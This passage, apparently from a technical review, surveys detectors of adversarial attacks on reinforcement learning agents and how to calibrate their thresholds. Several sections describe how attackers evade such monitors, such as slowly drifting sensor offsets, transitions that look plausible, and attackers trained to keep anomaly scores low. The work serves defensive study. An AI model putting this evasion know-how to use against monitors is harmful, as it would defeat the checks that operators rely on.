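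A likely explanation is that the predictor builds each new frame from old ones. If all the recent frames contain the same pattern, the predictor can copy it into the next frame, and the policy then makes the same mistake on the predicted frame as on the observed one. Lin and colleagues had considered an attacker who tries to make the predictor generate a misleading frame, but they knew of no predictor that could be manipulated this way. Universal perturbations may have this effect even when the attacker does not intend it. The low returns do not confirm this explanation, because they could also occur if the detector flagged the attack but the action based on the predicted frame was a bad one.

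### Prediction errors in the state itself

When an observation consists of a few sensor readings instead of thousands of pixels, the detector can compare the readings directly. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use an ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same task. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state. The detector draws samples $\tilde{o}^{(i)}_{t+1}$ from these distributions, and its score is the smallest error among them:

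$$e_{t+1} = \min_i \big\|o_{t+1} - \tilde{o}^{(i)}_{t+1}\big\|.$$

Taking the minimum error over sampled predictions accounts for randomness in the environment. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce one unit to the left or one unit to the right. The average prediction is that it stays in the middle, so either true outcome has an error of 1. If the samples include both bounces, the minimum error is close to zero for either true outcome and about 1 for an observation that the ball stayed in the middle. However, the minimum error is also close to zero when an attacker reports the bounce that did not happen.

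Haider and colleagues built their detector for unfamiliar situations in general, and most later work on prediction errors has the same aim. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these errors typically grow later in a sequence, particularly near its end or when objects come into contact, so a fixed threshold can produce alarms that reflect this trend and not an anomaly. The paper's statistic compares how much support two fitted models give to a transition and to the same transition in reverse. For example, a dropped object falls and does not rise again, so a sensor that reports it rising produces a transition that runs backward in time. The paper's tests include corrupted observations, faults in the actions, and changes in the environment.

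Much simpler statistics can also detect faults. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the mean over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. Averaged over standard tests, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and needed about one six-hundredth of the computation. The result probably does not carry over to small adversarial changes. A perturbation with budget ε can directly shift the mean of any coordinate by at most ε, so the mean will change little unless the perturbation also changes the agent's behaviour and leads the agent into unusual states.

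A false sequence of observations that obeys the dynamics leaves the one-step prediction error unchanged. For example, a vehicle's position readings might normally be within 5 centimetres of the prediction. If an attacker adds a constant offset of a metre, only the first false reading produces an unusually large error, because every later prediction starts from a position with the same offset. If the offset instead grows by 1 centimetre per step, no reading produces an unusually large error, and after 100 steps the vehicle is a metre from the position its sensors report.

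Predicting further ahead makes such a drift easier to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) monitors the errors of a recurrent network that predicts autoregressively, using its own earlier predictions as input. A forecast that starts before the attack would differ from the false readings by the full metre after 100 steps. But the network's own errors also accumulate over those steps, so the drift is detectable only if it exceeds them.

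### Transitions compared with clean clusters

Majadas and colleagues avoid the need for a predictive model by comparing each transition with recorded ones. They write a transition as a single vector that contains the state, the action, the next state and the reward. From 200 clean episodes they collect about 25,000 such vectors and sort them into *k* clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places *k* centres so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre. The test statistic is the distance from a new transition τ to the nearest centre,

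$$d(\tau) = \min_j \|\tau - c_j\|,$$

and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds the threshold for that cluster, which is the average distance of the cluster's own clean members from their centre.

This threshold is so strict that a detector using it would flag about half of all clean transitions. If the members of a cluster are spread evenly over a disc, 56% of them are farther from the centre than the average distance. If they follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, 46% are. The exception is a task with so few possible transitions that each one has its own centre, such as the 10-by-10 grid world that Majadas and colleagues used. With 512 or more clusters, the distances between clean transitions and their centres fell to zero, so the detector flagged any transition that did not occur in the clean runs.

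With 1,024 clusters, Majadas and colleagues reported detection accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 in the grid world, 0.69 to 0.86 in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.61 to 0.80 in Mountain Car (driving a weak car up a hill) and 0.83 to 1.00 in Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). These figures are hard to interpret because they come without a false positive rate. An accuracy of 0.61 would be little better than chance if the same threshold flagged half of the clean transitions. They also varied a single threshold for all clusters and plotted ROC curves, which include the false positive rate. The AUROC was above 0.8 in the grid world and CartPole, and lower in Mountain Car, where the changes were small and many hardly affected the car's path.

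One attack altered every observation, two altered observations only at moments that were important according to the agent's action values, and one learned when to attack by weighing damage against the number of attacks. The learned attack was among the easier ones to detect because it drove the agent into states it rarely visited. It also caused false alarms, because the agent was still in unfamiliar states after the attack stopped and the detector flagged unaltered transitions. Majadas and colleagues count these alarms as errors, although an operator might find them useful, since the attack had put the agent in those states. Attacks at the start of an episode were harder to detect because clean episodes also begin in many different ways.

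A false observation passes this test if the reported move is one that the agent makes on clean runs. In the maze, the attacker could wait until the agent moves up, then report a legitimate move from the previous square and keep reporting legitimate moves from there. The vehicle with the constant offset also passes if clean runs include the false positions. Including the reward in the vector helps when the attacker cannot alter it, because the rewards must then be plausible for the false path. Tests based on the Bellman deviation, the mismatch between successive value estimates and the reward, also use this link between observations and rewards.

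### Patterns of successive actions

Tekgul and Marchal's detector, AD³ (action distribution divergence detector), monitors the agent's actions and ignores its observations. A trained agent tends to choose certain actions after others. For example, after moving the Pong paddle up, it may usually move it up again. AD³ keeps a table of the probability of each next action given the current one. An attack that repeatedly alters the agent's choices changes these probabilities.

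The detector works as follows:

1. The agent plays 12 clean episodes, from which AD³ estimates the clean table.
2. It plays another 24 clean episodes. AD³ builds a new table during each one, computes its KL divergence from the clean table at every step, and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of these values.
3. In use, AD³ builds a table for the current episode and starts computing the divergence after an initial period.
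4. It raises an alarm when the divergence stays above the threshold for a large enough share of a window of steps.

Suppose that on clean runs the agent follows "up" with "up", "still" and "down" with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and that under attack these become 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The divergence from the clean row to the attacked one is 0.41. Chance also produces divergence. If the actions were independent draws, a row of three probabilities estimated from *n* of them would diverge from the true row by about 1/*n* on average, or 0.05 after 20 draws and 0.005 after 200. A detector can therefore distinguish an attack from chance only after the agent has chosen many actions.

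Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ in three games against five attacks with a budget of 0.01. The attacks were the one-step gradient attack, the three universal perturbations above, and a version of the averaged-gradient attack that computes a new perturbation in each episode. In each game they used three agents, trained with DQN, A2C and PPO, which gives 15 set-ups per game. They ran ten episodes per set-up and treated each episode as one case. They reported recall (the TPR) and precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

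In Pong, precision and recall were both 1.0 in all 15 set-ups. In Freeway, both were 1.0 in 12 of the 15. The other three had no false alarms but missed some attacks, with recall of 0.8 for the one-step attack on the DQN agent, and 0.5 and 0.6 for the two averaged-gradient attacks on the PPO agent. These attacks changed as few as 20% to 30% of the actions in some episodes, so the table changed less. They also did less harm, leaving the agent's return high.

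AD³ performed worst in Breakout. For the DQN agent, it detected every episode under four of the attacks, but its precision was only 0.7. If there were as many clean episodes as attacked ones, it must have flagged about 43% of the clean ones. Against the fifth attack, both precision and recall were 0.2. Results for the other two agents were better, but not perfect. Detection is difficult because an agent under attack in Breakout loses quickly, sometimes within 112 steps. Tekgul and Marchal shortened the initial period to 60 steps and the window to 40, so the first alarm based on a full window would come at step 100. By then the table is based on few actions, and clean episodes can also look unusual.

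These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Tekgul and Marchal chose the percentile, the window and the other settings by searching for the best F1 score on the same attacks they used to report results. An operator who has never seen the attack cannot tune the detector this way. In Breakout, the required share of steps above the threshold was 0.6 for the DQN agent and 0.8 for the other two. In Pong, the same settings worked for all three agents, so the choice probably mattered less there. The samples were also small. A detector with a true detection rate of 74% would catch all ten of ten attacked episodes about 5% of the time.

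In a further experiment, Tekgul and Marchal had a DQN agent play Pong under each attack and suspended the game when an alarm was raised. They counted a loss if the opponent reached 21 points before AD³ raised an alarm. The undefended agent lost every game, but with AD³ it lost none at a budget of either 0.01 or 0.02. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' robustly trained agent lost no games at 0.01 but at least 90% of them at 0.02. With Visual Foresight, the agent lost all its games under the averaged-gradient attacks and none under the one-step attack.

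The zero for AD³ means that its alarms came in time, not that the agent played well, since a suspended game is not a win. False alarms did not count as losses, so a detector that stopped every game immediately would also have scored zero. Suspension makes sense where stopping does much less harm than losing, as with a robot that can stand still, but it is of little use to a vehicle at speed.

Tekgul and Marchal designed AD³ for attacks that continue throughout an episode. They point out that an attacker could attack less often, which would do less damage, or use a few altered observations to lure the agent into a particular state. The table also has a more basic gap, because it does not record the situation in which the agent acted. If an attacker delays every frame by ten steps, the agent may produce much the same sequence of movements ten steps late. The agent would then miss the ball,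 but the frequencies of successive actions could stay almost the same.

### One agent watching another

Other agents can supply the missing information about the situation. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents pursue a shared reward, and each has its own observations. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) trains each agent to predict its teammates' actions. If an attacker misleads one agent, the others can notice that its actions no longer fit the situation as they observe it. The attacker cannot prevent this by making the victim's observations consistent, because the other agents use their own sensors, which the attacker does not control.

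The predictor is a recurrent network that takes the observer's own observations up to the present and gives a probability *p(a)* for each action of the teammate. When the teammate takes action $a_t$, its normality score is

$$z_t = \log \frac{p(a_t)}{\max_a p(a)}.$$

The score is zero for the most probable action and negative for any less probable one. If the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the least likely action scores log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. If all three are equally likely, every action scores zero, so the score does not penalise a teammate for being unpredictable. The observer averages the scores over a window, or over the whole episode so far, and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

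Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, a pursuit game called Tag, and a task in which five agents collect food on a grid. One attack controlled the victim's actions directly to minimise the team's reward. Another perturbed the victim's observations so that the victim would choose such actions itself. Counting each episode as one case, the AUROC for the observation attack was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in Tag and 0.873 in the food task. For direct control, it was 1.0 in both battles, 0.980 in Tag and 0.979 in the food task. In the larger battle, where an episode can last 150 steps, the average detection delay was under ten steps at a false positive rate close to zero. Detection took a larger share of the episode in Tag, because the first few moves are almost random and score near zero with or without an attack.

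Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces that a robot applies to its joints. The network now predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the score compares the density at the chosen action with the density at the peak:

$$z_t = \log\frac{f(a_t)}{f(\mu)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a_t-\mu).$$

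This score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action and the prediction. If the teammate's actions follow the predicted distribution, the squared distance again has a chi-squared distribution, with *d* degrees of freedom, one for each dimension of the action. Its mean is *d* and its variance is 2*d*, so the score has mean −*d*/2 and variance *d*/2 in every situation. The detector can therefore use a single baseline, although the predictions change at every step. It uses a CUSUM test to add up deviations in both directions. A score that is too high is also suspicious, because actions that always fall at the centre of the prediction are too regular.

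On clean runs, the average score was −2.010 in a task where the theory gives −2, and it was similarly close in three others. This is weak evidence for the Gaussian assumption, although Kazari and colleagues take it as support. Training adjusts the covariance to maximise the likelihood of the observed actions, and when the covariance has the best overall scale, the average squared distance equals *d* whatever the true distribution is. The variance of the score would be a better check, since it rises if the actions have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

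All the attacks in the 2025 experiments changed the victim's actions directly. One attacker trained a policy to minimise the team's reward, another chose actions at random, and a third shifted each normal action slightly in the direction that lowered the victim's own value estimate. The table shows how well the detector separated attacked episodes from clean ones, and how much reward the team lost under each of the two simpler attacks as a share of its loss under the trained attack.

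| Task | Trained attack, AUROC | Random actions, share of loss | Random actions, AUROC | Small shifts, share of loss | Small shifts, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 | 66% | 0.995 | 32% | 0.674 |
| Tag | 0.993 | 91% | 0.843 | 31% | 0.653 |
| World Comm | 0.995 | 66% | 0.677 | 27% | 0.884 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 | 18% | 0.997 | 9% | 0.581 |

The detector was very good against the most damaging attack, but it was much weaker against some attacks that still did substantial damage, which contradicts Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can evade detection. In World Comm, a pursuit game in which the team's leader has a nine-dimensional action, random actions cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4. This was two thirds of the loss under the trained attack, yet the AUROC was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, where robots carry a package together,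 the small shifts lowered the reward from −12.7 to −42.7 with an AUROC of 0.674.

Small shifts are hard to detect because the altered action stays near the centre of the predicted distribution. Kazari and colleagues adapted the 2023 detector by dividing each dimension of the action into intervals. This version did better against small shifts in Tag (0.858) and World Comm (0.913), perhaps because a small shift can move an action into a different interval. It did worse against the trained attack in all four tasks, and it scales badly with the number of dimensions. With three intervals per dimension, a nine-dimensional action has almost 20,000 combinations, and the network needs an output for each, while the Gaussian version needs 54 outputs.

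The predictor also has to learn how the dimensions of an action vary together. When Kazari and colleagues treated them as independent, the AUROC against random actions fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. They also had the observers apply a version of Zhang, Sun and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector to their own observations. Its AUROC against the trained attack was only 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. These observations were genuine, and a teammate's misbehavior did not make them unusual enough to detect reliably.

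An attack leaves the normality score unchanged if the victim's actions remain plausible to its teammates. This is easiest when the teammates have little information about the victim's situation, because their predictions are then vague. It is also possible when the task depends on precise coordination, because a small change in behaviour then does great harm. In the food task, Kazari and colleagues trained an attacker that took the score into account. It did as much damage as the unrestricted attack, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time.

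## Estimating how the statistic behaves on clean runs

The designer of a detector must estimate the baseline distribution from the statistic's values in a limited number of clean episodes. If the estimate is poor, the false positive rate in use will differ from the one the designer intended, no matter how good the statistic is.

The simplest way to describe the baseline is with a mean and a standard deviation, which a designer can estimate from little data. But they determine a false positive rate only if the designer also assumes a shape for the distribution. A threshold three standard deviations from the mean flags 0.27% of clean cases under a normal distribution, but can flag up to 11% under other distributions. An empirical percentile avoids this assumption. The designer sorts the clean values and sets the threshold at, say, the tenth largest of 1,000. However, this threshold depends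 on only the largest few values, and *n* clean values are too few to set a threshold for a false positive rate much below 1/*n*. Fitting a parametric family, such as the chi-squared distribution for Mahalanobis distances, uses all the data and allows thresholds beyond the largest clean value, but more data will not remove the error if the family is wrong.

### Separate episodes for fitting and for the threshold

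Most detectors must fit a covariance matrix, a predictor, a set of clusters or something similar before they can produce a score. The fit picks up accidental features of the data used for it, so scores on those data are misleadingly low.

The Mahalanobis detector can give much higher scores to new clean observations than to the ones used to fit it. Suppose the designer fits one Gaussian group to 1,000 independent clean observations with 512 activations each, and the activations are Gaussian. The squared distance then averages about 512 on the fitting data and about 1,050 on new clean observations. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the fitting scores would be near 564 and would flag almost every new clean observation. The chi-squared threshold of 589 would also fail, because it is only valid when the covariance matrix is known exactly. With 50 activations instead of 512, the average on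 new clean observations would be only about 53.

The threshold data should come from different episodes than the fitting data. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so a random split of the steps would put near-copies of the fitting data into the threshold data. AD³ avoids this by using separate clean episodes for its table and its threshold. If only one long recording exists, the first scores after the fitting portion can still depend strongly on the fitted detector, as Barber and Pananjady (2025) point out in *Predictive inference for time series*. This is a reason to leave a gap between the fitting and threshold portions.

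### The sampling error of a clean percentile

If the threshold is the tenth largest of 1,000 independent clean values, its true FPR is the share of the baseline distribution that lies above it. For any continuous distribution, the shares above each of the 1,000 values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the FPR is the tenth smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 10/1,001, or about 1%, and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. In 95% of cases, the true FPR lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

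Each deployed detector's true FPR is one draw from this distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, stress that the usual guarantees cover only the distribution's mean. In their example, a designer who has 30 clean values and wants an FPR of at most 10% sets the threshold at the third largest value. The true FPR then has a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%.

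A parametric fit can reduce this error. If the 1,000 values are normally distributed, a one-sided 1% threshold computed from their mean and standard deviation gives an FPR with a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, half that of the percentile threshold. Whether this is worth the risk of assuming the wrong distribution depends on how much clean data there is.

### What correlated steps are worth

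Successive steps of an episode resemble each other, so 1,000 steps contain less information than 1,000 independent values. In an extreme case, the record consists of 100 independent values, each repeated ten times. The tenth largest of the 1,000 is then the largest of the 100, and the true FPR follows a Beta(1, 100) distribution. Its mean is still about 1%, but its standard deviation is about as large. The true rate has a 13% chance of exceeding 2%, compared with about 0.5% for 1,000 independent values.

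In less extreme cases, Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, gives a formula for data that come in independent groups of *m* values, such as episodes of *m* steps:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_I}.$$

Here $\rho_I$ is the average correlation between one value exceeding the threshold and another value in the same group exceeding it. It can differ greatly from the correlation between the values themselves. Noonan constructs pairs of uncorrelated values whose crossings of the 90th percentile have a correlation of 4/9. The effective sample size also depends on the threshold. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows had an effective sample size of about 217 for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. But crossings of a high threshold remain strongly correlated if clean scores become extreme in long bursts, for instance whenever the ball is close to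 the paddle.

Even a small correlation matters when episodes are long. With ten episodes of 500 steps and $\rho_I = 0.02$, the 5,000 values are about as informative as 455 independent ones. If the designer instead takes 50 random steps from each of 100 episodes, the 5,000 values are about as informative as 2,500 independent ones. More episodes are better than longer ones. When lengths vary, *m* becomes the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which gives long episodes more weight. This formula assumes that length is unrelated to the score, which is doubtful when episodes end early because something went wrong.

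Thinning the data, for example by keeping only every tenth step, makes the remaining values closer to independent. It adds no information, so it is mainly useful for making the simple Beta formula approximately correct. Block resampling keeps all the data and preserves the correlation within each episode. The designer draws whole episodes at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, computes the threshold, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the thresholds estimates the sampling error. This estimate is poor when there are only a few episodes, particularly for extreme percentiles, because resampling cannot produce a score larger than any in the record.

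A related question is whether the alarm rate on new clean runs differs from the target by more than chance. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, answer it by cutting the threshold data into blocks and measuring how much the share of values below the threshold varies between them. If $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of these shares times the block length, the standard error of the new rate is

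$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}},$$

where *n* is the number of values behind the threshold and *n′* the number of new ones. In two simulated series, the true error was 1.40 and 1.97 times what the formula for independent data gives. A test based on that formula, which should have wrongly rejected the target rate 5% of the time, did so 16% and 32% of the time. The block method brought this down to about 5.5% with half a million values. With 512 values it still rejected too often (11% and 13%), until a correction for the small number of blocks brought the rates close to 5%.

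Very persistent dependence is harder to handle. Zhai and colleagues simulated a series whose correlations decay so slowly that their sum is infinite. They targeted an exceedance rate of 10% and used more than a million values to set the threshold and more than a million to check it, but the measured rate still ranged from about 6% to 16% in 95% of cases. Clean episodes that start afresh limit this problem, but a controller that runs continuously for months may have no such episodes.

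### Splitting one clean record into two halves

Some statistics compare a set of recent observations with a clean set. Their baseline is the value when both sets are clean, so the designer needs pairs of clean sets. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024), the agent charged and discharged a building's battery in a simulation based on real weather and electricity data. An episode covered a year in hourly steps, and a second episode would have been almost the same as the first, so the paper had only one clean record.

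Their statistic was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of observations within each set with the similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of observations. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical observations and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines what counts as distant. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same. A resampling test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value as large as the one found.

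Broda-Milian and colleagues first split the year by consecutive months, weeks or days, and then into odd and even hours. Each time, the test indicated that the two clean halves came from different distributions (*p* < 0.05). Some of these differences are real, since winter weather differs from summer weather. Correlation between hourly observations probably contributed too. A week has 168 of them but only a few independent weather patterns, and a test that shuffles single hours treats every hour as independent.

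The split that worked assigned 12 random hours of each day to one half and the remaining 12 to the other, so both halves contained every season, weekday and weather pattern equally. Repeating the split 100 times gave 100 clean MMD values, which served as the baseline.

This baseline suits the experiment better than it would suit a defender. Broda-Milian and colleagues compared the attacked observations with the true observations from the same hours. A slightly altered copy of a data set is closer to the original than data from different hours, so it is not surprising that one attack had an MMD below every baseline value, even though it raised electricity consumption by nearly 10%. A defender does not have the true observations and can only compare this year's observations with those from earlier years. As Broda-Milian and colleagues note, changes in weather and consumption habits would then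 increase the MMD without any attack.

The choice of data also mattered. Applying the test to the absolute changes from one hour to the next, instead of to the observations themselves, clearly separated the same attack from clean data. The attack kept each reading plausible but made the sequence less smooth.

### Attacked observations in the clean data

The episodes a designer assumes are clean may contain attacks or sensor faults. Attacks in this data raise the estimated threshold, which makes later attacks of the same kind harder to detect. Suppose a statistic has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean data, and attacks shift it by 6. If 5% of the supposedly clean values come from attacks, the estimated mean rises to 0.3 and the estimated standard deviation to 1.65. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean then rises from 3 to 5.2, and the detection rate falls from 99.9% to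 78%. With 10% contamination, the detection rate falls to 22%.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) limits this effect. It looks for the most tightly packed part of the data and ignores the rest. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their work on the Mahalanobis detector, apply it separately to the activations for each action. The target is the subset of *h* observations, out of *n*, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means that the ellipsoid describing their spread has the smallest volume. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the standard algorithm searches step by step:

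1. Choose a small random subset and compute its mean and covariance matrix.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of all *n* observations from that mean.
3. Keep the *h* observations with the smallest distances, and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset stops changing. The determinant never increases from one round to the next.
5. Start again from many other random subsets, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
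6. Enlarge the covariance matrix by a constant factor, because the central *h* observations vary less than the clean data as a whole.

The last step matters for the false positive rate. If *h* is 75% of the data and a single clean statistic is normally distributed, the standard deviation of the central 75% is only 0.61 times that of the full distribution. Without the correction, a threshold meant to be at three standard deviations is at 1.8, and the false positive rate is about 7% instead of 0.27%.

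A smaller *h* protects against more contamination but uses less of the clean data. The method also cannot distinguish contamination from rare, legitimate situations. If an agent spends 2% of its time in an unusual part of the game, the MCD may leave those steps out, and the detector will then flag similar steps when it is deployed.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared the ordinary and robust distances in six Atari games, on test sets with half the observations altered. They set the nominal FPR at 5% and reduced the activations to 50 dimensions. The robust version was usually more accurate, even when the fitting data were entirely clean. In Enduro, it detected weak random noise with 86.7% accuracy, while the ordinary version was close to chance at 50.5%. Against adversarial perturbations in the same game, the ordinary version was more accurate, at 99.4% compared with 95.9% for the robust version.

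The robust version's accuracy was exactly 95.9% in five of the six Enduro tests, which suggests that it flagged every altered observation and that all its errors were false alarms. Its false positive rate would then be about 8%, compared with at most 1.2% for the ordinary version. Some of the robust version's advantage against noise may therefore come from a stricter effective threshold. Comparing the two versions at equal false positive rates would show how much.

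### Baselines that depend on the situation

If the clean statistic's distribution changes during an episode, a single baseline for all steps can be wrong for every step. Suppose the clean statistic is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in the first half of an episode and 2 in the second. A single threshold would have to be about 4.05 for an overall FPR of 1%, and nearly all false alarms would occur in the second half. For an attack that raises the statistic by 3, the detection rate would be 15% in the first half and 83% in the second. With a separate threshold for each half, each set to a 1% FPR, the detection rate would be 75% in both.

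Such drift occurred in Mittag and colleagues' clean LunarLander runs, where one detector's scores after step 166 were higher than its earlier scores in 81% of comparisons. The designer can estimate a conditional baseline for each phase of the episode or each action, but each baseline then has less data. Thirty clean episodes supply at most 30 values for any one time step, and even a threshold at the largest of them has an expected FPR of 1/31, or 3.2%. A few broad phases are therefore usually more practical than a baseline for every step. Baselines for each action also share a weakness of the Mahalanobis detector, because an attack can switch the baseline by changing the action. Baselines based on the time step avoid this weakness, because an attacker who alters only observations cannot change the time step.

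If the policy is still learning, the baseline changes because the agent visits different states and the network's activations for the same state shift. At each update, Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore re-estimate the mean and covariance matrix for each action from a moving window that holds a fixed number of recent observations. A longer window makes the estimates less noisy but more outdated. In their training experiments, the full covariance matrix did not always beat a simpler distance that treated the activations as uncorrelated. They attribute this partly to noisy estimation.

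The window also creates a feedback loop because it contains only observations that the current detector accepted. Each update cuts off the tails of the clean distribution, so the next estimate of the spread is too small and the next threshold too strict. For a single normal statistic with a nominal FPR of 5%, the actual rate rises to 8.8% after one window of filtered data and settles near 18%. With a nominal FPR of 1%, it settles at about 1.4%. A designer can correct the estimated spread for the missing tails, as the last step of the MCD does. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead fit a second detector to the rejected observations and decide at random when the two detectors disagree, which returns some of the wrongly rejected observations to the window.

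### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false positive rate and without any assumption about the shape of the baseline. To limit the FPR to α, the designer sorts *n* clean scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.01 this is the 991st, or the tenth largest. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the clean scores and the new one would be equally probable in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most α.

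The steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable. Shuffled frames of Pong would show the ball jumping around the screen, and a high score at one step makes a high score at the next more likely. Barber and Pananjady investigated why conformal methods often work well on time series anyway. They assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. For a detector fitted on separate data, their result implies

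$$\text{FPR} \le \alpha + \min_{\tau}\left[\frac{\tau + L}{n-L+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right].$$

*L* is the number of earlier steps that the statistic uses, and β(τ) measures how much the series still depends on its past after a gap of τ steps. Suppose the target FPR is 1% and the dependence disappears after 50 steps. If the statistic uses only the current step, the average FPR is at most 1.5% with 10,000 clean steps and 6% with 1,000. If it also uses the previous 199 steps, the limit with 10,000 clean steps is about 3.5%. The bound cannot be improved by much, since Barber and Pananjady construct series for which the excess over the target is about a quarter of what the bound allows. The bound applies to the average over all possible clean records, so it does not include the sampling error of a particular threshold.

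Work from 2026 extends these results but leaves gaps that matter for reinforcement learning. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) covers processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, such as a fixed policy acting in a Markov decision process. Its prediction intervals become valid as the amount of data grows, provided that β(τ) vanishes. That condition can fail even for simple series whose current value encodes their whole history. Zhai and colleagues do not need it, but their bound is looser and of little use for a target as low as 1% unless the record is very long. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) states that its guarantees do not cover repeated refitting or non-stationary series, so they do not apply to moving windows or to episodes with distinct phases.

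Treating each episode as a single unit restores exchangeability if the episodes are independent and the policy and environment stay the same. The designer records the largest score in each clean episode and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. The guarantee then covers the share of clean episodes with at least one false alarm, even if steps within an episode are dependent. However, a limit of 5% per episode requires at least 19 clean episodes, and a limit of 1% requires at least 99.

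Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim a different guarantee, on the true positive rate (TPR), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector has five neural networks that each reconstruct the new state from the previous one. The statistic is the reconstruction error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar transitions. They run the agent for *M* consecutive clean steps, sort the 5*M* errors, and set the threshold so that a share δ of them falls below it. The detector flags a transition if all five of its errors reach the threshold. They state that this guarantees a TPR of 1 − δ if the clean data are numerous and representative.

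Errors on clean transitions contain no information about how large the errors will be on altered ones. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is so low that 95% of clean errors exceed it. The detector flags a transition only when all five networks' errors reach the threshold, so it would flag between 75% and 95% of clean transitions, depending on how closely the networks agree. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed TPR brings a high FPR. The TPR is at least as high as the FPR only if altered transitions produce errors at least as large as clean ones, which an attacker may be able to prevent. Even then, requiring all five errors to reach the threshold lowers the guarantee from 95% to 75%. With δ = 0.99, the same procedure is an ordinary conformal detector with an FPR of about 1% or less, but the promised TPR is also only 1%.

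The calibration also relies on consecutive steps, and Prashant and colleagues give no argument that these are exchangeable. The five errors for each transition are not independent, so the 5*M* values count as at most *M* independent ones. Prashant and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated control tasks, changing physical parameters such as gravity or randomly perturbing the agent's actions. The overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, higher than that of the four detectors they compared it with. This supports using the reconstruction error as a statistic, but it does not test the guarantee, which concerns one particular threshold.

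## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed attacks and their costs

Once the designer has a baseline, the threshold determines how often the detector raises an alarm on clean runs and how many attacks it misses. The right balance depends on how common attacks are, how much damage they do and what happens after an alarm. Most of the rules that designers use to set the threshold are based only on the data and don't include these factors.

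### Rules for choosing a threshold

The most familiar rule places the threshold a fixed number *t* of standard deviations from the clean mean. Chebyshev's inequality limits its FPR for any distribution. Every flagged clean value lies at least *t* standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is at least *t*²σ². The average squared distance over all clean values is σ², so the flagged share cannot exceed

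$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{1}{t^2}.$$

At *t* = 3, Chebyshev's inequality limits the FPR to 11.1%, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. If values at the threshold are flagged, a statistic reaches this limit when it equals its mean in 16 cases out of 18, lies exactly three standard deviations above it in one, and lies exactly three below it in the other. Real statistics are rarely so extreme. A designer who relied on the inequality alone to guarantee an FPR of at most 1% would need *t* = 10, but the attacked observations in the report's first example averaged only 3.5 standard deviations above the clean mean.

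Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen avoid the problem by choosing *t* so that the desired share of observations in a clean run lies beyond it. Their rule is therefore a percentile of the clean data, expressed in standard deviations. The table shows why this matters by comparing the FPR of five rules that flag only high values, for a normal statistic and for an exponential one, which is never negative and has a long upper tail. The FPRs do not account for sampling error in the estimated percentiles.

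| Threshold | FPR, normal | FPR, exponential |
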